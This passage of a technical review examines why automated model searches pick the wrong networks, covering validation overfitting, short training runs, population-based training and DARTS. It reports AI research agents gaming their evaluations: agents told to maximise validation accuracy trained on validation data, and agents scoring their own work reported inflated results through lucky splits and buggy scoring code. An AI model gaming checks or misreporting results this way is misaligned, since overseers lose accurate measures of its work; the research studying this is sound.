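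Bertran and colleagues used automated searches to test a third explanation, that successful strategies are short. They gave agents running on Claude Opus eight tasks, including some on image classification, language modelling and census data. An explorer agent edits a training script, trains a model and receives its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. Whenever the explorer sets a new best score, a second agent condenses its strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, then starts afresh with that prompt, some starter code and the training data, but without access to the validation set or the explorer's code.

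At 38 of 41 such points, reproducers given a 32-token prompt came within 5 per cent of the explorer's validation score or beat it. With an empty prompt, they only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts did convey the strategy. One explorer had built a small GPT with about 30 non-default settings, and a 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce its performance. An 8-token prompt left out the batch size and two other settings, and performance dropped sharply. The explorers' scores on held-out data also stayed close to their validation scores on all eight tasks.

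To test this explanation where it could fail, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets or wrong labels, which reward memorisation. Explorers began to train on validation examples, and at 38 of 102 points the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at only 6 of the other 64 points, but they failed at all 38 of the inflated ones because the inflated part of the score did not fit into the prompt.

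The experiment is good evidence against large-scale memorisation in ordinary searches, but weaker evidence against small errors. A 5 per cent margin allows a reproducer to fall 4.5 points short of 90 per cent accuracy, which is more than many searches gain in total. A lucky result can also have a short description. Changing the seed from 42 to 137 in Karpathy's autoresearch would take a few tokens at most to describe, and a reproducer using the same code and seed would get the same lucky score. Most of the validation sets were large (5,000 to 50,000 examples), and training on validation data is a much cruder fault than gradual fitting through scores. Claude may also have seen parts of these public datasets before the experiment, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge, and limiting the prompt would not keep that knowledge out.

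### Noise or memorisation?

Several of the researchers who reported the 9-to-13-point gap later examined its cause in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an evolutionary search in which up to eight language-model agents write and improve training scripts in parallel. The researchers tested the search on 30 Kaggle competitions and measured its percentile rank, roughly the share of entrants that its final submission would have beaten.

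The earlier agents had each chosen their own validation splits and reported their own scores. AIRA2 instead divides the labelled data once, before the search. Agents train on 80 per cent. The system scores every candidate on a further 10 per cent, in a separate container, and keeps the labels hidden from the agents. The last 10 per cent plays no part in the search and only serves to choose the final submission. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran the system with the old arrangement:

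| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Chosen and reported by the agents | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Progress stopped after the first day with self-reported scores but continued for all three days with the fixed evaluation. The fixed evaluation's advantage was 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72 according to the table, but 13.0 and 18.4 according to the paper's text. Each figure in the table has a standard error of about four points, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

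Test performance rose steadily during the search whether the final submission was chosen by the scores that guided the search or by scores on the untouched 10 per cent, and the difference between the two methods was marginal. If the search had fitted the particular examples it used for scoring, the first method should have worked worse and worse as the search went on, and the second should have worked better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise rather than memorisation caused the earlier decline, because lucky splits gave inferior candidates the highest scores. They also observed bugs in agents' scoring code that gave a candidate a perfect score whatever the data, after which no real improvement could outscore it.

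The timing also suggests that gradual overfitting did not cause the gap, since the gap should then have started small and grown. The old arrangement was already 16.5 points behind after three hours, when the search had reused its data far less than it would after 72 hours.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from noisy splits and how much from self-reported scores, because the new evaluation changed both at once. Only the separate selection set was tested on its own, and it made little difference. Fixed splits would help even without misreporting, because shared errors cancel when all candidates are scored on the same examples. Even with the new evaluation, choosing by test score would have improved the result by about four points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

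The gaps between validation and test results have been modest on other benchmarks that hide the test set from agents. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 18 research tasks, with 100 experiments per run. On their normalised scale, average test gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, and the average absolute difference between validation and test gains ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, or 13 to 30 per cent of the test gain, depending on the agent. Because these differences are absolute, they include cases in which the test result was better than the validation result, and noise alone would make them positive.

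In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a 29-task benchmark from September 2026, hidden test scores kept rising on average throughout 24-hour runs. The company also condensed what agents had found into a one-sentence hint and gave it to fresh agents for a short run. For Claude Opus 5, the hint raised the average hidden-test reward from 0.44 to 0.55, compared with 0.59 at the end of the full search. With the hint, Muse Spark 1.3 nearly matched its full-search reward. This independently supports the idea that what searches discover is mostly short and general, since one sentence can't hold many facts about individual validation examples.

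Small validation sets are also a problem for agents. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) analysed 10,469 experiments in which two language models designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Validation and test rankings had a correlation of only 0.71. With 1,500 videos split 80/10/10, each ranking was based on about 150 videos, so the two would have disagreed somewhat even without overfitting.

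The experiments suggest that searches rarely memorise a validation set of several thousand examples when they receive only scores. Most of the harm comes from noisy comparisons, which a small validation set makes noisier.

### Untouched data, new splits and one-bit answers

The first score on data that played no part in the search is unbiased, however often the search reused its validation set. If designers adjust the search after a disappointing test score and then test again on the same data, the test set becomes a second validation set. Holding out a test set also does not improve the architecture the search selects. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 118 datasets in which reserving extra data to choose the final configuration made the result worse because less data remained for the search.

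Avoiding bad choices during the search is harder. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) says overtuning has no commonly agreed solution. Repeated cross-validation was the most dependable remedy in the analysis by Schneider and colleagues. Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of overtuning by 38 per cent compared with a single held-out set. But each candidate then needs 25 training runs instead of one, which is rarely practical for large networks.

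Reshuffling draws a new split into training and validation data for each candidate, so no candidate can keep its lead merely because it suits one particular split. This adds almost no computation, but candidates are no longer scored on the same examples, so the errors they would have shared no longer cancel when they are compared. Averaged over all settings, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more frequent and slightly larger. With a single held-out set and ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, it lowered the odds of overtuning by 23 per cent and led to better configurations. AIRA2 gained from switching from varying splits to fixed ones, though it also took the scoring away from the agents.

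Another approach limits how much information each evaluation reveals to the search. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder in 2015 for competition leaderboards. It stores the best score so far and releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats it. Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that returns a single bit for each submission, "improved" or "not improved".

The majority-vote trick from the start of this section doesn't work with such answers. Among 1,000 equally good lists, only about seven are expected to set a record, counting the first. The others all get the same answer, so the answers don't show which of them scored above 50 per cent.

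Rare improvements also make the description short. If the designers allow 1,000 submissions and stop the search after seven improvements, the positions of those improvements determine everything the search has learned from the validation set. With 10,000 examples, the error bound for the seventh winner is 4.5 points, compared with 68 points for exact scores. The designers have to fix both limits in advance, and the limit on improvements can end a search that is still making progress. Allowing 20 improvements would widen the bound to 7.0 points.

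On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit answers did as well on held-out data as explorers with full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, with 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, a sharper form of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points. One-bit feedback suits agents that try one idea after another, but evolutionary searches that rank a whole population and Bayesian optimisers that fit a model to the scores need more than one bit per candidate.

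## Why do short training runs favour the wrong networks?

More validation data and repeated runs reduce noise and overfitting, but not the systematic error from training candidates too briefly. Networks learn at different speeds, so a short run partly measures learning speed instead of final quality. Searches still use short runs because full training takes too much computation. Zela, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Deep Learning*, give typical figures of 20 epochs (passes through the training data) for each candidate during a search and 600 for the final network. With the same computation, a search that fully trained every candidate could therefore test only a thirtieth as many.

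### Learning curves that cross

Suppose that after t epochs network A has a validation loss of 2.0 + 3/t and network B has a loss of 1.8 + 6/t. B ends up with the lower loss, but A's is lower until the curves cross at t = 15, where 3/t = 0.2.

| Epochs | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| 15 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 30 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 300 | 2.01 | 1.82 |

A search with a 10-epoch budget picks A. If these curves are averages over many seeds, re-evaluation at 10 epochs will repeat the mistake. An evolutionary search will also generate new candidates from A.

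Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, give a condition for a safe early comparison. Take the gap between the two networks' final losses. Each network's loss must come within half that gap of its own final value and stay there. Here the gap is 0.2, so B needs 6/t < 0.1, which holds only after epoch 60. The order is already correct after epoch 15, but nobody watching the curves could be sure of that. In a real search the final losses are also unknown, so no finite amount of training can prove that a candidate is the best.

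In practice, the learning curves of different networks can cross. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) compared four language-model architectures trained for up to 3,600 epochs, and their ranking after 300 epochs differed from their final ranking. Zela and colleagues found that with 400 seconds of training per candidate, image classifiers with fewer blocks of layers in their first stage did better on average. With an hour of training, almost any number of blocks could work well.

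Short runs can also penalise a good training recipe. Zela and colleagues trained three sizes of a network with Shake-Shake, a technique that adds randomness to training to prevent overfitting. After three hours, the medium-sized network had a test error of 3.38 per cent and the largest 4.22 per cent, although the largest does much better when training lasts 1,800 epochs. They attribute this to the added randomness, which slows early progress. This matters for searches such as AgentNAS, which score each recipe after only part of its schedule.

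Language models may have a similar problem. Allen-Zhu writes in *Physics of Language Models* (2025) that Mamba and related architectures often predict text better early in training because they memorise quickly, but do poorly on complex reasoning. Longer training alone may not correct this, because prediction loss is an imperfect measure of reasoning.

### Wide and shallow cells

Many searches design a cell, a small module of layers that the full network repeats. In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) examined the cells found by five well-known searches. They defined a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path from input to output. They defined its width as the total width of the intermediate nodes that read directly from the cell's inputs, with partial credit for nodes that also read from other intermediate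 nodes. The five cells were close to the widest and shallowest that their search spaces allowed. For example, with four intermediate nodes of width c, the widest and shallowest cell has a width of 4c and a depth of 2. The cell found by DARTS, a gradient-based search, had a width of 3.5c and a depth of 3.

To find out whether such cells learn faster, Shu and colleagues randomly rewired them without changing their operations, then trained the originals and the variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The original DARTS cell converged fastest and most steadily, and the narrower and deeper the variants were, the more slowly they converged. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the narrower variants failed to train. Randomly changing the operations while keeping the connections hardly affected convergence, so the wiring seems to matter most.

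Their explanation uses a standard result about stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using gradients estimated from small batches of examples. With a constant learning rate γ below 1/L, the expected squared gradient after N steps is at most

2(f₀ − f*)/(Nγ) + Lσ²γ

Here f₀ is the initial loss and f* is the lowest possible loss. L measures how abruptly the gradient can change as the weights move, and σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates. A smoother loss has a smaller L, which allows larger steps and reduces the second term. More accurate gradient estimates have a smaller σ², which also reduces it.

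Shu and colleagues plotted the loss and the gradient variance around the trained weights. Wide, shallow cells had smoother losses and less noisy gradients than their rewired variants. Simplified cells with only linear operations suggest why. In the widest cell, each node multiplies the input by one weight matrix. In the narrowest, the nodes form a chain, so several matrices multiply the input in turn, and the others amplify a change to any one of them. If the largest eigenvalue of every matrix is 1.5, the bound on L for the fourth matrix in the chain is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as large as in the widest cell. But an upper bound doesn't prove that every deep cell has a rougher loss.

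Fast convergence did not reliably lead to better final accuracy. Shu and colleagues compared popular cells with 13 rewired variants each, and in every case except AmoebaNet, the product of an evolutionary search, some variants had higher test accuracy than the original. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, since the best of 13 scores benefits from the winner's curse. A second test avoids that problem. They rewired all five popular cells to be as wide and shallow as possible and trained them to convergence:

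| Dataset | Cells with lower test error after the change | Cells with higher test error | Size of the changes in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 4 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0 | 5 | 0.17 to 0.94 |

The changes on CIFAR-10 are small enough to be noise, and those on the other two datasets go in opposite directions. The experiments therefore show that fast convergence is a poor guide to final quality, but they don't show that wide cells are bad. Shu and colleagues didn't rerun a search with longer training to see whether it would choose deeper cells. Brief training is a plausible cause of the preference for wide cells, but three of the five searches also shared weights between candidates, which distorts scores in other ways.

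### Learning rates that are too low

Short runs mislead hyperparameter searches too. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found that methods that tune the learning rate by looking a limited number of steps ahead usually choose rates that are far too low. Their paper, *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, calls this short-horizon bias.

They explain it with a noisy quadratic model. The loss is a bowl, ½ Σ hᵢθᵢ², where θᵢ is the distance from the minimum along direction i and hᵢ is the curvature. At each step the optimiser sees the same bowl with its minimum moved by random noise of variance σᵢ². For gradient descent with learning rate α, the average squared distance in each direction then changes according to

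E[θ²] after the step = (1 − αh)² E[θ²] + α²h²σ²

The first term is progress towards the minimum and the second is noise. Progress is quick in steep directions and noise soon limits further improvement, so lowering α helps immediately. In flat directions, where h is small, progress is already slow and lowering α slows it further.

An example with two directions shows the conflict. Let the steep direction have h = 1 and the flat one h = 0.01, both with σ² = 1. The steep direction starts at the noise level of a learning rate of 0.5, and the flat one starts 10 units from the minimum. The average losses are:

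| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 throughout | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 for 450 steps, then 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

A search that compares learning rates after 10 steps picks 0.05, which gives the worst result after 500 steps. The best schedule keeps the learning rate high while there is still progress to make in the flat direction, then lowers it at the end to remove the noise.

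Wu and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 directions for 250 steps. A schedule that chose the best learning rate and momentum (how much of the previous update carries over) for just the next step ended at a loss of 63.9. The best fixed settings reached 42.2, and a schedule optimised for the final loss reached 4.3. The bias arises only with both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, or with equal curvature and noise in all directions, planning one step ahead is optimal in this model.

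The bias also appeared in real networks. Wu and colleagues tuned learning-rate schedules for a small classifier of handwritten digits, using horizons of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the training loss under the 100-step schedule was more than a thousand times that under the 20,000-step schedule. The difference in classification error was much smaller, though the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still clearly undertrained.

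### Learning rates that are too high

A more recent search had the opposite problem. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents at Google that proposes, codes and tests changes to a recommendation model. With a reduced budget of training steps, the system consistently chose very aggressive learning-rate schedules, with rates as high as 3.0. This problem differs from the system's batch-size shortcut, which made the evaluation itself easier.

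The noisy quadratic model offers a possible explanation. In a single direction, the best learning rate for the next step is

α = A / (h(A + σ²)), where A = E[θ²]

When the weights are far from the minimum, with A = 100σ², this gives 0.99/h. When they are close to it, with A = σ²/100, it gives 0.0099/h, a hundred times lower. A short run from fresh weights spends most of its time far from the minimum, where large steps lower the loss fastest. Wu and colleagues mostly tuned the rate for networks that had already done some training, where reducing noise lowered the loss fastest.

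The learning-rate schedule probably matters as well. A short run that ends with a falling learning rate can take large steps first and remove the noise afterwards. In the quadratic model, adding 50 steps of decay to the end of each trial made higher rates look better. Wu and colleagues also removed the noise from their look-ahead by using the same batch of data throughout, and the tuned rates became so large that training was unstable.

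A short training run favours whatever lowers the loss before the run ends, which can be a high or a low learning rate depending on where training starts and how it ends. Applying this to RecEvolve is an inference, because Pan and colleagues checked their short runs against full runs of two million steps but don't report a controlled comparison with longer runs, the reduced number of steps or the optimiser. The optimiser matters because a learning rate of 3.0 is extreme for some optimisers and less so for others.

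### Successive halving

A search can avoid choosing one budget for all candidates by starting with short runs and extending only the promising ones. Successive halving does this in rounds. In the version that Jamieson and Talwalkar analysed, every round gets an equal share of the total budget and removes the worse half of the candidates. Other versions keep the best third. Such a search might train 27 candidates for 10 epochs each, then extend the best nine to 30, the best three to 90 and the last one to 270. This takes 810 epochs, compared with 7,290 for training every candidate fully.

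In the crossing-curves example, network B now only has to be among the best nine at 10 epochs, and by 30 epochs it is ahead of A. But a network with a loss of 1.7 + 12/t, which would eventually beat both, is still at 2.90 after 10 epochs and may well be eliminated.

The method therefore depends on each round predicting the next. Zela and colleagues measured this in their CIFAR-10 search with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated:

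| Training time | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 seconds | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 20 minutes | | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 1 hour | | | 0.86 |

Each ranking predicted the next one well, but the 400-second ranking barely predicted the three-hour ranking. Part of this drop is a selection effect. As Zela and colleagues point out, most candidates that trained for three hours had already done well in shorter runs, and it is harder to rank candidates that are all good. The search records also can't show how many slow starters were rejected, because those networks never finished training. Designers can estimate the number by training a random sample of the rejected candidates to the end.

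Hyperband, a common fix, runs successive halving several times with different starting budgets, so that some candidates get a longer first run. BOHB, which Zela and colleagues used, extends Hyperband by using a model to choose promising candidates instead of drawing them at random. Both methods rely less on the shortest runs, but they do not remove the bias.

Another repair is to rank candidates by their predicted final loss. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on stored learning curves from three types of ad-click prediction model. The predictor worked fairly well, but it first needed 8 to 64 fully trained candidates to learn from. Using the same computation to keep more finalists gave better results. When ordinary successive halving started with 256 candidates and fully trained at least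 32, it kept the best one in all 100 trials. This is encouraging evidence for a simple repair, but it comes from one dataset, and the safe number of finalists will differ elsewhere.

### Population-based training

Population-based training trains a group of networks in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, and compares them while they are still learning. At regular intervals, it replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a low-scoring network with those of a better one, then changes the hyperparameters slightly. This produces a schedule of hyperparameters that change during training, in about the time of a single run.

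These frequent comparisons favour immediate gains over final accuracy. Lowering the learning rate usually raises validation accuracy at once, so networks whose rate drops early replace those whose rate stays high, even if the replaced networks would have ended up more accurate. This is the same bias towards low learning rates as in the quadratic model, and here the search cannot recover the better runs because it overwrites their weights.

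In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) compared learning-rate schedules on ImageNet. Schedules found by population-based training lowered the learning rate early and reached an average test accuracy of 71.7 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for a hand-tuned schedule. Their modified method, FIRE PBT, designed to correct this, reached 76.5 per cent.

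FIRE PBT divides the networks into groups, one of which competes on current accuracy as usual. It scores each member of the other groups by copying its weights to a separate evaluator network, training that network with the hyperparameters of the next, greedier group, and measuring how fast accuracy rises. A network with a high learning rate can then score well despite low current accuracy, because its accuracy will rise quickly once the rate falls. The method assumes that if two networks have similar accuracy and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will finish better. This is plausible, but it still predicts the final result from a short stretch of training.

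*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) divides networks into groups that are compared at different intervals, so some networks train for longer before each comparison. This method beat ordinary population-based training on simulated control tasks. The paper did not test it against FIRE PBT, citing "reproducibility challenges", so it is unclear which of the two works better.

### How to test a cheap budget

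Designers can test a short training budget by fully training a sample of candidates and comparing the early ranking with the final one. Two recent searches for quantum neural networks did this. *QNAS* (2026) trained randomly chosen architectures and found correlations above 0.8 within the first few epochs. In *Q-PhotoNAS* (2026), Spearman's correlation reached 0.86 after two epochs on one dataset. On a smaller dataset, it was 0.76 after four epochs and 0.95 after five.

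Such figures can be too optimistic. If the early score comes from the same training run as the final score, the two share a seed and therefore some of the same random variation. More importantly, a random sample contains many bad architectures, which are easy to tell from good ones, but a search needs to distinguish between good ones.

Suppose that final accuracy varies across networks with a standard deviation of s, and that a short run adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The correlation between short-run and final accuracy is then s/√(s² + 0.5²). Over a whole search space with s = 4 points, it is 0.99. Among the top candidates, where s might be 0.3 points, it is 0.51. The correlation is lower because the top candidates differ much less in final accuracy, while the short run's error stays the same size.

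Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained 62,208 configurations of a small network for 100 epochs, each with four seeds. The correlation between short and full runs fell when they counted only the best configurations, whose final results were closer together. In *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), the correlation between search scores and scores after longer training was 0.90 for 20 randomly drawn architectures, but 0.73 for 20 proposed by the trained search. With so few architectures, the difference could be chance, but it is in the same direction as Klein and Hutter's result.

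Whole-list correlation can even be higher for the worse of two rankings. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (2025) gives an example with ten networks. In a similar example, one quick evaluation orders the best five networks correctly but reverses the worst five. It finds the best network, and its Spearman correlation with the true ranking is 0.76. Another evaluation reverses the best three and orders the rest correctly, so it returns the third-best network despite a correlation of 0.95.

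*RANK-NOSH* (2021) reports that, on a standard collection of architectures, the ranking after a few epochs reached a correlation of 0.6 with the final ranking, and uses this to support stopping weak candidates early. That is reasonable if the search trains the survivors for longer, but a correlation of 0.6 is too low for choosing a winner.

Better checks measure accuracy at the top of the ranking. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (2020) uses precision at K, the share of candidates in the top K per cent by low-compute score that are truly in the top K per cent. *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search* (2025) also reports N@K, the best true rank among the K candidates with the highest predicted scores. An N@10 of 1 means that fully training the ten finalists would find the best network, while an N@10 of 40 means that the 39 best networks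 are not among them.

The way a search saves computation also affects the ranking. *EcoNAS* (2020) compared many reduced-compute settings and found that, for the same number of training steps, training on more examples for fewer epochs preserved rankings better than the reverse. Narrowing the networks was also more reliable than shrinking the images.

The test sample should include candidates from late in a trial search, since the short-run score will have to separate candidates like these, and each full run should use a new seed. Designers can then see how far down the short-run ranking the candidates that perform best after full training fall. If the best of 50 ranks ninth after a short run, training only the top three in full would miss it.

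## How does sharing weights between candidates distort their scores?

Short training runs save computation, but each candidate still needs its own run. A supernet removes that need. It contains, at every position, all the operations that the search may use there, and each candidate is one route through it. Candidates with the same operation in the same position share that operation's weights. NAS-Bench-Macro, a small search space that researchers use for testing, has eight layers with three options each, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 networks, but a supernet for this space has only 8 × 3 = 24 operations to train.

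In the simplest version, each training step picks one candidate at random and updates only its weights, using one batch of examples. After many thousands of steps, the search scores candidates on the validation set with their supernet weights, then trains the highest-scoring one from scratch. Sharing weights reduced the compute needed for a search from thousands of GPU days to about one, as Yu, Sciuto and colleagues note in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019).

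A supernet score measures how well a candidate works with weights that other candidates have also changed. Scoring the candidate again in the same supernet repeats the error, so re-evaluation helps only if the candidate is trained separately.

### How DARTS chooses an architecture

DARTS, the best-known gradient-based search, does not sample candidates but runs all the operations at once. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, search for a cell whose nodes hold intermediate results. Each connection between two nodes, or edge, offers several operations. They include convolutions, which slide small learned filters across the image, and pooling, which summarises neighbouring values. The edge computes a mixture of them all:

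ō(x) = Σ pₒ o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′)

The architecture parameters α can take any value. The formula for pₒ, called the softmax, turns them into positive shares that sum to one, so one operation's share can grow only if at least one other share shrinks.

DARTS takes a single training step instead of training the weights w to convergence before each change to α. The step is w′ = w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), where ξ is a learning rate and the gradient is with respect to w. DARTS then adjusts α to lower the validation loss at w′, updates w on the training data, and repeats. A faster version sets ξ to zero, so that w′ = w.

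At the end of the search, DARTS converts the mixture into an ordinary network. For each intermediate node of an image classifier, it keeps the two incoming operations with the largest shares, each from a different node, and deletes the rest. It then discards the supernet's weights and trains the resulting network from scratch.

The largest share is often fairly small. *Fair DARTS* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) lists the seven shares on one edge after a search. They ranged from 0.112 to 0.176, and the second largest was 0.174. The top operation on that edge is therefore chosen by a lead of 0.002, and keeping only that operation removes 82 per cent of the mixture.

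### The takeover by skip connections

One of the operations is a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. It has no weights to learn, but it makes the supernet much easier to train. On an edge with a convolution and a skip connection, the mixture is p_conv · conv(x) + p_skip · x, so the convolution only has to learn a correction to the input. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, relies on the same kind of sum. Raising α for the skip connection therefore lowers the supernet's validation loss, and the skip connection's share of the mixture grows. Rounding then keeps the skip connection and deletes the convolution that made the combination useful.

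Chu and colleagues call this an "unfair advantage" because it helps an operation win the competition more than it helps the final network, which makes the skip connection a shortcut. They argue that the collapse also needs exclusive competition, which the softmax creates because raising the skip connection's softmax weight lowers those of the convolutions. In four searches on CIFAR-10, skip connections accumulated after about 20 epochs and in the worst case took five of a cell's eight places. On ImageNet, DARTS removed 11 of 19 layers by choosing skip connections for them. The resulting network reached 66.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.6 per cent for one from Chu and colleagues' modified search, which removed only one layer.

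Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, showed that the failure is not confined to unusual cases by running standard DARTS on four reduced search spaces and three image datasets. In a space that offered only a convolution or a skip connection on each edge, DARTS chose skip connections for almost all the edges. The average test error on CIFAR-10 was 4.42 per cent, compared with 2.91 per cent in the full space, even though a smaller space should be easier to search. Another space offered a convolution or an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in a cell, and the average error was 6.95 per cent.

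A fifth space had only 81 architectures, and Zela and colleagues trained all of them in advance. DARTS came close to the best one, but its choices got worse from about epoch 40, even though the supernet's validation error continued to converge. Zela and colleagues interpret this as α overfitting to the validation set. But if skip connections really do make the supernet better, they would also lower its error on fresh validation data, and the problem is mainly that the supernet is the wrong thing to measure.

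### Sharp curvature

Zela and colleagues found that the curvature of the validation loss with respect to α was a better warning sign. They computed λ, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. During standard searches, λ rose along with the test error of the network that DARTS would have returned. Across 24 architectures from one space, the correlation between λ and test error was 0.867. *μDARTS* (2021) also reports that λ kept rising during a standard search.

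Rounding may be the explanation. Near a minimum, moving α by a distance d in the steepest direction raises the loss by about ½λd². Rounding moves α a long way, so it should raise the loss more when λ is large. Zela and colleagues measured the supernet's accuracy before and after rounding, and it never dropped much when curvature was low. But DARTS discards the supernet's weights after rounding, so a drop measured with those weights doesn't directly explain why the network is still poor after training from scratch.

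High curvature also doesn't always mean a bad network. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) reports searches where λ grew but the networks matched or beat those from regularised searches. In one space, three runs ended with λ at 0.13, 0.27 and 0.43, and their networks reached 97.30, 97.39 and 97.37 per cent accuracy. Curvature often accompanies the collapse, but these experiments don't show that it is the cause.

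### What the architecture parameters measure

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, argue that much of the problem comes from how the final operations are chosen. Even in a well-trained supernet, an operation with a larger α is not necessarily more useful. They tested this by keeping only one operation on an edge, training the rest of the supernet until it converged again, and measuring its validation accuracy. On three randomly chosen edges, the ranking by α did not reliably match the ranking by accuracy. In the search space with only convolutions and skip connections, α was larger for the skip connection on 12 of 14 edges, but the supernet was more accurate with the convolution on half of the edges.

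Their explanation is that all the edges in a cell estimate roughly the same result. If so, reordering them should do little harm. Swapping two edges in every cell of a trained DARTS supernet lowered its test accuracy from 88.4 to 81.1 per cent. Similar layer swaps lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 93.9 to 83.2 per cent. But the accuracy of VGG, an older network without skip connections, fell from 92.7 to 9.8 per cent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

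Let m* be the result that the edges estimate, x the input to one edge, and V_skip the variance of x − m*. Let V_conv be the same variance for the convolution's output. If the two errors are independent and the convolution has share p, the variance of the mixture's error is

p² V_conv + (1 − p)² V_skip

which is smallest at p = V_skip / (V_conv + V_skip). The input x already combines several operations from earlier edges, while the convolution's output comes from just one, so x is usually closer to m*. If V_conv is three times V_skip, the best mixture gives the skip connection 75 per cent. As the supernet improves, x gets closer to m* and the skip connection's share should rise further. Wang and colleagues found that its lead did grow with the supernet's accuracy.

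A large share for the skip connection therefore means that the signal reaching the edge is already good, but the network may still need the convolutions that made it good. On this account, training the supernet better makes the final choice worse, whereas Chu and colleagues emphasise how skip connections help the supernet train. The two explanations are compatible, but neither explains why DARTS chose noise, which doesn't carry a signal forward and can't be expected to be close to m*.

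### Why sampled supernets misrank candidates

Supernets that train one sampled candidate at a time need no α and no rounding, but shared weights still distort the scores. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, share a single weight w. A and B work best at w = 1, and C works best at w = −1. Training that samples all three equally often minimises their average loss, which puts w at 1/3.

| Candidate | Loss | Loss with its own best w | Loss at w = 1/3 |
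|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 + (w − 1)² | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.32 + (w − 1)² | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.10 + (w + 1)² | 0.10 | 1.88 |

C would be the best of the three by a wide margin if it had its own weight, but it comes last in the supernet because A and B determine most of the shared weight.

Yu and colleagues measured such errors with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.2 means 60 per cent of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50 per cent from guessing. They first tested 32 small recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, and trained each one separately ten times to find the true ranking. Against that ranking, ten supernets with different seeds had an average τ of −0.004, ranging from −0.12 to 0.28.

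Image classifiers did better in the smallest space, but τ fell as the space grew:

| Nodes per cell | Architectures in the space | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 0.441 |
| 5 | about 2,500 | 0.314 |
| 6 | about 64,000 | 0.214 |
| 7 | about 423,000 | 0.195 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to greater sharing, though larger spaces also differ in other ways. They also held the number of nodes fixed and varied how many weight matrices the candidates shared. Correlation was generally lower with more sharing, but they computed each correlation from only three architectures.

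An earlier study by Gabriel Bender and colleagues found a strong correlation between candidates' scores in the supernet and their scores after separate training. Yu and colleagues point out that the study estimated this correlation from a small sample and trained its supernet differently, by randomly dropping operations. The size of the error may therefore depend on how the supernet is trained.

Their most direct evidence comes from removing weight sharing while leaving the search algorithms in place. They used two algorithms, ENAS, which trains a controller by reinforcement learning, and NAO, which uses a performance predictor. Each ran ten times on the seven-node space, first with supernet scores and then with accuracies from separate training:

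| Search | Mean accuracy, shared weights | Mean accuracy, separate training | Best rank, shared weights | Best rank, separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 91.83 | 93.54 | 96,939 | 4,610 |
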